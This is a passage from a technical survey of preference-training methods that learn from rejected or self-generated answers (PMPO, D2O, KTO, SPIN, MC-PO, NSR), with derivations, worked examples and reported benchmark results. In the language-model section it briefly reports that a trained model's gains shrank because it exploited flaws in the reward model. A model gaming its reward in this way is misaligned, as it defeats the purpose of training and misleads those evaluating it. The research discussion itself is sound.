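PMPO doesn't need paired answers, and a prompt can have any number of preferred and rejected ones. Its KL term also covers every answer the reference model gives. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't determine either probability on its own. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination.

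### Subtracting the undesired distribution

The optimum of the reject-only objective has a simple form, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues do not write it out. Collecting the terms for each answer gives

$$J_{\mathrm{reject}} = \sum_y \big[\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \mu(y)\big] \log \pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

If $\beta$ is above 1 and no bracket is negative, the best policy is proportional to the brackets:

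$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \mu(y)}{\beta - 1}$$

Training therefore subtracts the undesired distribution from a scaled-up copy of the reference model's distribution. If the difference is negative for any answer, the objective has no maximum, because it rises without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero.

With C and D both labelled bad, the results are:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Optimum? |
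|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | towards 0 | towards 0 | no |
| 1 | towards 1 | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0 | no |

A forward KL penalty normally preserves the probability of harmful answers along with that of good ones. At $\beta = 2.5$, which is exactly $1/f$, the subtraction cancels this effect for C and D and leaves it unchanged for A and B. With a larger $\beta$, the model keeps some probability on the harmful answers.

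The last two rows show where gradient training leads if each answer has its own logit. At $\beta = 2$, the brackets for C and D are −0.15 and −0.05, so training pushes both down forever. The good answers suffer little damage in this example, since the refusal, B, keeps a probability of 0.30. B disappears only when $\beta$ is 1.25 or lower. In a real model, endless pushing could also harm other answers because they share parameters.

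Abdolmaleki and colleagues' conference poster, *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, gives a looser condition for learning from negatives alone, $\beta \ge 1$. For a language model, this is necessary but not sufficient. The exact requirement is that $\beta$ be at least the maximum of $\mu(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is $1/f$ when some answers always fail. A value just above 1 is therefore enough for a language model only if the reference model almost always fails. It is also enough for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, where the condition matches Huo and colleagues' result that total negative weight must stay below total positive weight.

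The exact condition is a problem for safety training, where failures may be rare. If the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, $\beta$ must be at least 1,000, and the KL term will dominate the objective. A single $\beta$ also suits some prompts better than others. At $\beta = 2.5$, a prompt with an 80 percent failure rate under the reference model would still have a 67 percent failure rate at the optimum, while a prompt with a 10 percent failure rate would have no optimum.

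Repeating the process with the trained model as the new reference has the same problem. With $\beta = 5$, the share of harmful answers in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.25 in the first round and to 0.06 in the second. A third round would need $\beta$ to be at least 16.

The derivation also assumes that the rejected answers are fresh samples from the reference model. A human-written negative of several hundred tokens may have a reference probability far below one in a billion. If it is the only negative in the dataset for a prompt, $\mu$ gives it all the weight, and no practical $\beta$ meets the condition. In the example, labelling only C as bad raises the minimum $\beta$ to 3.33. At that value, the policy becomes 0.57 for A, 0.29 for B, zero for C and 0.14 for D. D is harmful but unlabelled, so the KL term preserves it along with A and B, and its probability rises in the same proportion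 as theirs.

### The same quantity inside D2O

PMPO and D2O look different, but they are closely related when D2O draws its anchors from a fixed reference model. The comparison appears in neither paper and follows from a few lines of algebra. Write $\alpha_D$ and $\beta_D$ for D2O's weights on the negatives and the anchors. If both averages are exact and both of D2O's reference models are $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, its margin is

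$$m = \alpha_D\left(-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log \pi] - \frac{\beta_D}{\alpha_D}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \pi)\right) + \text{constant}$$

The expression in parentheses is PMPO's reject-only objective with $\beta = \beta_D/\alpha_D$. D2O puts it inside a log-sigmoid, which shrinks the updates for a prompt as its margin grows. PMPO doesn't shrink updates this way and relies on the KL term to limit how far the policy moves.

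Duan and colleagues gave both terms the same weight, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$ in PMPO, so D2O has no stationary point unless the anchors and the negatives have the same distribution. This also holds for anchors drawn with a safety instruction, because the total weights on the two sides still cancel. D2O therefore depends on the sigmoid, and on stopping after one epoch, to limit how far the policy moves. Halving the anchor weight corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$, which restrains the policy even less. This helps explain why it gave a much lower harmfulness score.

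IPO, one of the baselines in D2O's experiments, limits the policy differently. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that IPO and PMPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ push on answers in the same way up to a constant factor, but that PMPO penalizes the average log-ratio between the reference model and the policy, while IPO penalizes the variance of that log-ratio. IPO's penalty is quadratic, so it eventually outgrows the push on the rejected answer, and any positive $\beta$ gives a finite optimum. However, IPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

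### Experiments on functions and simulated bodies

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO with accepted samples only ($\alpha = 1$), rejected samples only ($\alpha = 0$) and both ($\alpha = 0.5$). In most experiments, they drew four samples from a lagging copy of the policy, scored them, and labelled the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. Because half the samples are always rejected, $f$ stays near 0.5 and failures don't become rare, but a rejected sample is only worse than the accepted ones and may still be good.

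The simplest test was to find the minimum of standard mathematical functions, such as the Rosenbrock function, using only these labels. All three versions moved towards the minimum. Learning from rejected samples alone works here because the reference copy is updated every 100 steps, so the policy keeps moving away from the worse half of a region that is itself improving. DPO, trained on the best and worst of the four samples, did about as well as the combined version.

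In the DeepMind Control Suite, a policy controls simulated bodies that must walk, run or handle objects. A separate network estimated the value of each of the four sampled actions, and the program ranked them by that estimate. PMPO matched or beat its predecessor, MPO, which learns from weighted good samples. DPO did well when the policy chose among discrete actions, but with a Gaussian policy it needed a $\beta$ of 20 and learned slowly.

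The researchers then trained each version with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The last row below gives the minimum from the algebra above, with half the samples rejected:

| | Accepted only | Rejected only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ needed in the control tasks | any value worked | above 1 | above 0.5 for the best results on all tasks |
| $\beta$ needed for an optimum to exist | any value | 2 | 1 |

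Learning from rejected samples alone quickly collapsed without the KL term. Values between the two rows worked even though the objective has no optimum there for a policy over discrete answers. The moving reference probably explains part of this, since training never reaches its limit against any one copy. The Gaussian policies also need only $\beta > 1$ if their spread changes little.

### Robot stacking

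The clearest numbers come from a simulated robot arm that had to stack coloured shapes using camera images. The policy could not collect new experience, so the researchers used 140,000 attempts recorded during an earlier training run. They trained a value network on all the data and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected. In place of an exact KL term, they used behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to imitate every recorded action. This is equivalent to a forward KL penalty toward whatever produced the recordings.

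| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

Adding rejected actions to imitation more than tripled the reward, while adding accepted actions hardly changed it. The recordings contained many bad attempts, and imitation alone copies them. The rejected actions cancelled part of that bad data, which is consistent with the subtraction formula. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

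### Language models

For the language experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences split them into the top two and the bottom two. Training took about 4,000 steps.

The researchers estimated the KL term on answers sampled from the reference model, using the technique that Amini and colleagues study. The PMPO poster lists the need for an accurate KL estimate as a limitation of learning from negatives.

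All three versions raised the reward. Training on both accepted and rejected answers was faster than training on either alone, and was competitive with DPO. Accept-only training was stable at any $\beta$, but reject-only training needed a large enough $\beta$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the condition as $\beta > 1 - \alpha$. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but the advantage shrank late in training, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting flaws in the reward model.

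These results show that a language model can learn from rejected answers alone without collapsing if the KL term is strong enough. The researchers measured general reward, not harm, so the results don't establish that the method makes a model safer. The ranking would also suit safety training poorly, because if all four answers to a prompt are harmful, the combined version still makes two of them more probable, much as DPO trains a model to prefer one of two unsafe answers. Reject-only training with absolute labels would avoid this but bring back the problem of rare failures. NFT, a later method for training on a model's own wrong answers, also splits the old model into a good part and a bad part.

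In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) later used PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft inside a learned simulation of it. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game after learning only from recorded play, although it did so in 0.7 percent of episodes. PMPO suited this work because it uses only the sign of each result, so tasks with different reward scales count equally.

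Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3, and replaced the forward KL with the reverse KL to keep the policy closer to reasonable behaviour. With this change, the optimum is no longer the subtraction target. An action whose probability falls to zero contributes nothing to the reverse KL, so if some action appears only among the negatives, no value of $\beta$ gives the objective an optimum. However, their negatives came from the current policy, so an action drops out of the data as it becomes rare.

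### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from unpaired labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $r = \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The loss for each answer is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

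The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of answer counts. The reference point $z_0$ stands for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. Sampling those answers would be slow, so the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then compares every answer in the batch with this one number. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it takes little compute.

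KTO pushes down an undesirable answer less strongly as the answer becomes rare, much as NPO does. It also pushes less strongly when the answer is far more probable than the reference point. This second effect can protect the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also make training have little effect on a harmful answer that the model has become very likely to give.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on general preference data and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

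| | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of the sigmoid | 42.0 | 6.1 |

In the last row, the loss on undesirable answers is gradient ascent, and the reasoning score collapsed even though the model also learned from desirable answers. The benefit of $z_0$ is less certain. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a similar loss that fixes $z_0$ at zero. On each dataset, one of the two losses was clearly better, but neither was better overall, and KTO took up to 60 percent longer to train.

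KTO can work with very few desirable answers. On Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the desirable answers and raised their weight, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33 to compensate. They suggest giving undesirable answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity. But training does not differentiate through $z_0$, KTO's estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, so $z_0$ only changes the size of each update. With no desirable answers, KTO would therefore have no equivalent of PMPO's KL term to keep the probabilities of the remaining answers close to the reference model's.

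## Negatives generated by the model: SPIN and MC-PO

KTO and PMPO both need a person or a reward model to label answers as undesirable. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which needs only a dataset of good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats that answer as the negative. This is the reverse of D2O, which uses the model's own answers as anchor samples and takes its negatives from people.

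### A game between two versions of one model

SPIN has two players, both of them the same language model at different stages. The opponent is the current model, $\pi_t$, which answers every prompt in the dataset. The main player is a function $f(x, y)$ that should score the dataset's answers above the opponent's:

$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathrm{data}},\, y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

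Here $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution from which the dataset's answers are drawn. Other decreasing convex functions could replace $\ell$, but a linear one would let the gap grow without limit, as in gradient ascent.

The opponent then looks for a policy that scores well under $f$ without moving far from $\pi_t$. It maximises the average of $f$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$. This is the RLHF problem again, and its solution is $\pi \propto \pi_t \exp(f/\beta)$. If $f$ must have the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_t)$, the policy inside the best $f$ is already the opponent's best reply. The two steps collapse into one loss:

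$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

SPIN uses the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the preferred one, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous version of the model as the reference. After each round, the new model becomes the opponent and generates new negatives.

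### Why training stops at the data distribution

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the model is at rest when it matches the data, and (for a suitable $\beta$) only then.

Suppose $\pi_t$ equals $p_{\mathrm{data}}$. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average loss, which is therefore the average of $\frac{1}{2}[\ell(m) + \ell(-m)]$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this is at least $\ell(0) = \log 2$. A model that remains at $\pi_t$ has a margin of zero on every pair and a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so no policy has a lower loss.

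Now suppose $\pi_t$ differs from the data, and consider the loss of the policy $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ itself. At $\beta = 0$ it is $\log 2$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, it changes at a rate of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, p_{\mathrm{data}})\big]$$

which is negative. For a small enough $\beta$, the data distribution therefore has a lower loss than the unchanged model, and training moves on. (The bracket is the Jeffreys divergence, which Duan and colleagues claimed for D2O.)

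A further theorem gives the exact optimum of one round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Each round tends to raise the probability of answers that the model gives less often than they appear in the data, and to lower the probability of those it gives more often. This process converges to the data only if $\beta$ is above 0.5, a condition that Chen, Deng and colleagues do not state when they conclude that it converges naturally. If the error is measured as the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the data's, each round multiplies it by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from an added constant. Chen, Deng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in every round but the last, and that value would multiply the error by −9.

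The four-answer example shows how bad this could get. Suppose the data give A a probability of 0.50, B 0.40, C 0.06 and D 0.04, and each round reaches its exact optimum:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $\beta = 5$, 1 round | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| $\beta = 5$, 10 rounds | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| $\beta = 1$, 1 round | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
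| $\beta = 0.1$, 1 round | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, 2 rounds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first round overshoots to a model that nearly always refuses, and the second overshoots to one that nearly always gives the harmful answer C. Real training stops long before the optimum, so SPIN at this setting depends on early stopping, much as D2O does, and the theorem does not explain why SPIN works.

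### The earlier self as the undesired distribution

In SPIN, an answer counts as bad only if the model produces it more often than it occurs in the data. This helps with coverage because the model's own distribution includes D in proportion to how often the model produces it, so D can appear among the negatives even if nobody has labelled it.

It also means that good answers are used as negatives. At the start of a round every pair has the same weight, so the expected push on an answer's logit is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{data}}(y) - \pi_t(y)$. The push is upward if the answer is more probable in the data than under the model, and downward if it is less probable. In the example, this difference is +0.10 for A, +0.20 for B, −0.24 for C and −0.06 for D.

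At the first step of each round, the negatives are exactly on-policy, so their expected gradient is zero. That step is therefore ordinary supervised training on the dataset plus some sampling noise. The negatives start to matter once the policy has moved away from the model that generated them.

Whether SPIN makes a model safer depends on the dataset. If the dataset's answers comply with dangerous requests more often than the model does, SPIN trains the model to refuse less often. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits the performance the model can reach.

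### Results by round

The SPIN experiment started from a version of Zephyr-7B that had already been through supervised training on UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. OpenAI models produced the UltraChat dialogues, although the paper calls the answers human, so the experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model towards the output of a stronger one.

The average covers the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of public tests. Three of the six are shown separately:

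| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of supervised training | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

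More supervised training on the same kind of data made the model slightly worse, while SPIN improved it by five points. SPIN overtook DPO in the second round without any preference labels. Running the first round for more epochs never matched the second round's results, so fresh negatives were necessary.

The gains shrink from 2.66 points to 0.19, which Chen, Deng and colleagues take as a sign that the model has reached its limit. This is doubtful because they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes would make the model change less even if it were still far from the data.

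### Instability and attempts to fix it

Later groups have found SPIN less steady. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that the official code departs from the published algorithm. From the second round on, half the negatives come from the model before last. The proof does not cover this reuse of old negatives. In their tests with Gemma-2B, the average score rose from 46.65 to 47.60 over three rounds when negatives came from the last two models, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 when they came from the last one alone.

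Both of those runs also had an extra KL penalty towards the original model, which amounts to replacing the reference model with a geometric mixture, $\pi_{t-1}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{1-\alpha}$. The model hardly improved with $\alpha$ below 0.8, so the runs used 0.95. The drawback is that, in principle, the penalty makes a model that matches the data drift back towards the original.

Three newer methods change the loss itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, score each answer separately. Their loss asks of every answer whether it came from the dataset or from the model, and with equal numbers of each it is

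$$L_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log \sigma\left(-\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, remove the reference model and add a term that ranks the latest model's answers above the original model's; they call the result T-SPIN. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, use the last three models both as sources of negatives and as references. Their method, TPAW, also multiplies a good answer's log-ratio by 6 whenever it falls below zero. Each group ran SPIN as a baseline. The last column gives its own method's score after the final round:

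| Run | Start | SPIN 1 | SPIN 2 | SPIN 3 | SPIN 4 | SPIN 5 | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| TPAW, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | – | 57.76 |
| TPAW, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | – | 65.77 |

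The rows use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are valid. SPIN's average varies by about a point in the first two rows. In the last two it is nearly flat after the first round, which looks more like SPIN running out of gains than like instability. Scores on single tasks vary more: in the SPACE experiments, SPIN's GSM8K score went from 38.29 to 32.85, then 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70.

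Both Wang groups attribute the problem to a vanishing gap between the model's answers and the dataset's. If the two answers are identical, their log-ratios cancel, the loss is constant, and every policy is optimal. This is correct for a single pair, but the whole objective does not necessarily become constant when the model matches the data. Two independent answers to an open question will almost always differ even if they come from the same distribution, and then, with exact averages, the logistic loss is minimized only if the model stays unchanged. The argument fits tasks with one right answer better. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas, 71.4 percent of the self-generated training formulas already matched the reference exactly, rising to 76.1 percent, and the gains faded after three or four rounds. A matching pair has no gradient, so it can waste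 computation but cannot change the model.

A likelier cause, to my reading of the mathematics, would be finite data, but "likelier" is as far as the evidence goes.

Each prompt comes with one dataset answer and one or two generated ones, so a large model can lower the loss by memorising which answers came from the dataset, even when the distributions of dataset and generated answers already match. The overshoot at small $\beta$ could add to this.

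All three groups also report the fault that DPO shows on ordinary pairs. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the dataset's answers fell during SPIN training, and the margin grew only because the reward of the model's own answers fell faster. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that in nearly half of the pairs, the dataset's answer had the higher implicit reward but the lower probability. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the good answers' reward stayed negative unless they added the extra weight.

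SPACE has the soundest theory of the three replacements. Its loss contains no $\beta$, so its exact optimum is the data distribution, with no overshoot. Unlike SPIN, T-SPIN has no fixed point at the data distribution. It uses no reference model, so the exact minimiser of its main term (at the published setting) is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_t$, which is uniform over all possible answers once the model matches the data. T-SPIN still scored well over five rounds, presumably because training never gets near that optimum.

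### Preference training as likelihood estimation

SPIN uses whatever the model writes as negatives. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, ask which wrong answer is most useful to train on. Their method is MC-PO, where MC stands for Monte Carlo, or estimation by random sampling.

They start from a probability model of preferred answers:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)}$$

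Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the negatives and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Fitting this model means minimising the negative log-likelihood of the good answers, which for one good answer $y_w$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\hat r(x, y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$$

The first term raises the probability of the good answer, and the second keeps the probability of every other answer down. Unlike the $Z(x)$ that cancels in DPO, the normalising constant $Z_\theta$ changes with the policy, so it has to stay in the training objective. It is also a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it.

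The remedy is to estimate it from samples. With $M$ negatives $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from $\mu$, and the good answer as $y_0$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\hat r(x, y_0) + \log \sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{\hat r(x, y_i)}$$

This is the loss of a classifier that picks the good answer out of $M + 1$ candidates. With $M = 1$, it is the DPO loss. On this view, the rejected answer in DPO gives a one-sample estimate of a normalising constant.

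With exact averages, the optimum is $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_{\mathrm{good}}/\mu)^{1/\beta}$, where $p_{\mathrm{good}}$ is the distribution of the good answers. The paper doesn't give this formula, but it follows from setting $p_\theta$ equal to $p_{\mathrm{good}}$. Replacing both $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\pi_t$ gives SPIN's optimum.

### Hard negatives and the one-step kernel

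The case for hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that the current model rates highly, comes from the gradient of the constant:

$$\nabla \log Z_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla \hat r(x, y)\big]$$

The average is over $p_\theta$, which gives more weight to answers with a high implicit reward, so a random draw from $\mu$ will often contribute almost nothing to the average.

Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, is a way to get approximate samples from such a distribution. A Markov chain is a sequence of random draws in which each depends only on the one before. A suitable chain would reach $p_\theta$ if it ran long enough. Contrastive divergence starts the chain at a real data point and stops after a few steps, often just one. MC-PO takes a single step:

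1. Start from the prompt and its good answer, $y_0$.
2. Take $L$ candidate answers from $\mu$.
3. Give each answer, including $y_0$, the weight $w_i = e^{\hat r(x, y_i)} / \sum_j e^{\hat r(x, y_j)}$.
4. Draw one answer at random with these weights and use it as the negative.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all the weights are the same and the kernel selects at random. It becomes more selective later. An answer's weight, and so how "hard" it is considered, depends on how much training has raised its probability relative to the reference model, not on how probable it is.

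Suppose that, partway through training, the good answer has an implicit reward of 0 and three wrong answers have 1, −1 and −3. In the DPO loss, the size of the update is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w))$:

| Wrong answer | Implicit reward | Size of update if chosen | Chance under random choice | Chance under the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
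| Medium | −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Easy | −3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The remaining 0.24 in the last column is the chance of drawing the good answer, which gives no update. Choosing the hard answer moves the model about fifteen times as much as choosing the easy one. The average update is 0.35 under random choice and 0.51 under the kernel.

In this example, the hard answer receives 87 percent of the downward push in the gradient of the four-way classification loss. It receives 70 percent under random choice and 95 percent under MC-PO. MC-PO thus concentrates on hard negatives more than the likelihood it is meant to estimate would require, because it selects a negative by difficulty and then applies a loss that weights by difficulty again.

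### Random, easy and hard negatives compared

For the main test, Chen, Liu and colleagues used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt from various language models. They took the top answer as the good one, dropped the runner-up as too close to call, and kept the other five as candidates. So other models wrote the negatives in this experiment, and the current model only selected among them. In another set-up, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its own candidates. A judge model compared the results with GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The win rates, in percent, are averages over three random seeds:

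| | AlpacaEval 2: DPO, random negative | AlpacaEval 2: MC-PO | Arena-Hard: DPO, random negative | Arena-Hard: MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Nectar | 25.07 | 30.86 | 42.01 | 52.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Nectar | 33.74 | 35.84 | 60.25 | 63.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own answers | 64.22 | 66.90 | 75.88 | 76.71 |

The largest gaps are the least certain because DPO's results on Mistral-7B varied by 7 to 12 points between seeds. On Llama, the advantage is 2 to 4 points with Nectar, and smaller on Arena-Hard when the model generated the candidates itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the candidates being too similar.

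They also tried always taking the candidate with the highest or the lowest weight. Taking the lowest gave poor and erratic results. Taking the highest did about as well as the kernel when all five candidates were available, and both methods got worse as the better-ranked candidates were removed from the pool. Selecting negatives with the kernel helped more than adding random ones. Going from one random negative to three raised the AlpacaEval score only from 33.74 to 34.36, while three from the kernel reached 37.40. Selection adds about 30 percent to the training time.

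Negatives that are too hard to tell from the good answer can damage training. In one experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues added a candidate that was the good answer with two tokens swapped. When DPO was trained only on these near-copies, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 1.08 percent. When the near-copy was one of several candidates, DPO with a randomly chosen negative scored 23.62 percent and MC-PO scored 28.98 percent. The researchers call MC-PO robust on this evidence, but it scored about seven points lower than it did on clean data.

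An online version, OnMC-PO, generates new answers from the current model three times during training. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 72.63 on AlpacaEval and 77.71 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO with random negatives matched it on AlpacaEval and scored 73.28 on Arena-Hard, so fresh answers account for all of the gain on AlpacaEval. The theoretical argument for going online is weak. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased if the good answer is itself a sample from $p_\theta$, but in that case the two terms of the likelihood gradient cancel on average, which leaves no training signal.

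None of these experiments measured harm, and the rankings show only that a candidate was worse than the best answer. A candidate the model rates highly may be a good answer that ranked third, and MC-PO would select it more often than random sampling would. Labels that mark an answer as harmful in itself would remove this problem, and the method would then most strongly penalize the listed harmful answers that training had made more likely.

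## Training on a model's own wrong answers: NSR and NFT

A ranking can show that one answer is worse than another, but not that it is bad. Many mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because they have known final answers, which let a short program mark any solution as right or wrong. Developers can sample as many solutions as they like from the current model and keep the wrong ones. These are samples from a precisely defined undesired distribution, the model's own output restricted to solutions that fail.

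### Negative Sample Reinforcement

Training with automatic marking usually rewards right solutions and penalises wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the loss for a prompt splits into two sums:

$$L_{\mathrm{PSR}} = -\sum_{y\ \mathrm{right}} \pi(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\mathrm{NSR}} = \sum_{y\ \mathrm{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

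Positive Sample Reinforcement (PSR) trains on only the first sum, and Negative Sample Reinforcement (NSR) on only the second. The NSR loss is the total probability of a wrong answer, so unlike the gradient ascent loss, it cannot fall below zero. The wrong answers are also sampled from the current model during training, so training seldom lowers the probability of an answer that has already become rare.

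Suppose a wrong solution contains the token $y_t$. Up to a constant, NSR changes the logit of each token $v$ at that position by

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi(y_t)\,\big(1 - \pi(y_t)\big) & \text{if } v = y_t \\ \pi(v)\,\pi(y_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the sampled token has a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives have 0.4 and 0.1, the changes to their logits are −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. Most of the removed probability goes to the alternative the model already favours. This works well when the model's second choice is usually right, but when the right token has a probability near zero, its logit hardly moves.

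Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, call this an exploration black hole. They studied a small model learning from a larger one's scores, where negative updates have the same form. After a short warm-up, standard training lowered the small model's average accuracy from 36.5 to 34.8 percent. When they had it copy the larger model's probabilities at positions with no positive signal, accuracy rose to 43.1 percent.

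The update also vanishes as $\pi(y_t)$ approaches 1. Zhu and colleagues see this as protection, because a wrong solution contains many tokens of ordinary grammar that the model should keep producing. But *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that it also protects mistakes the model is confident in.

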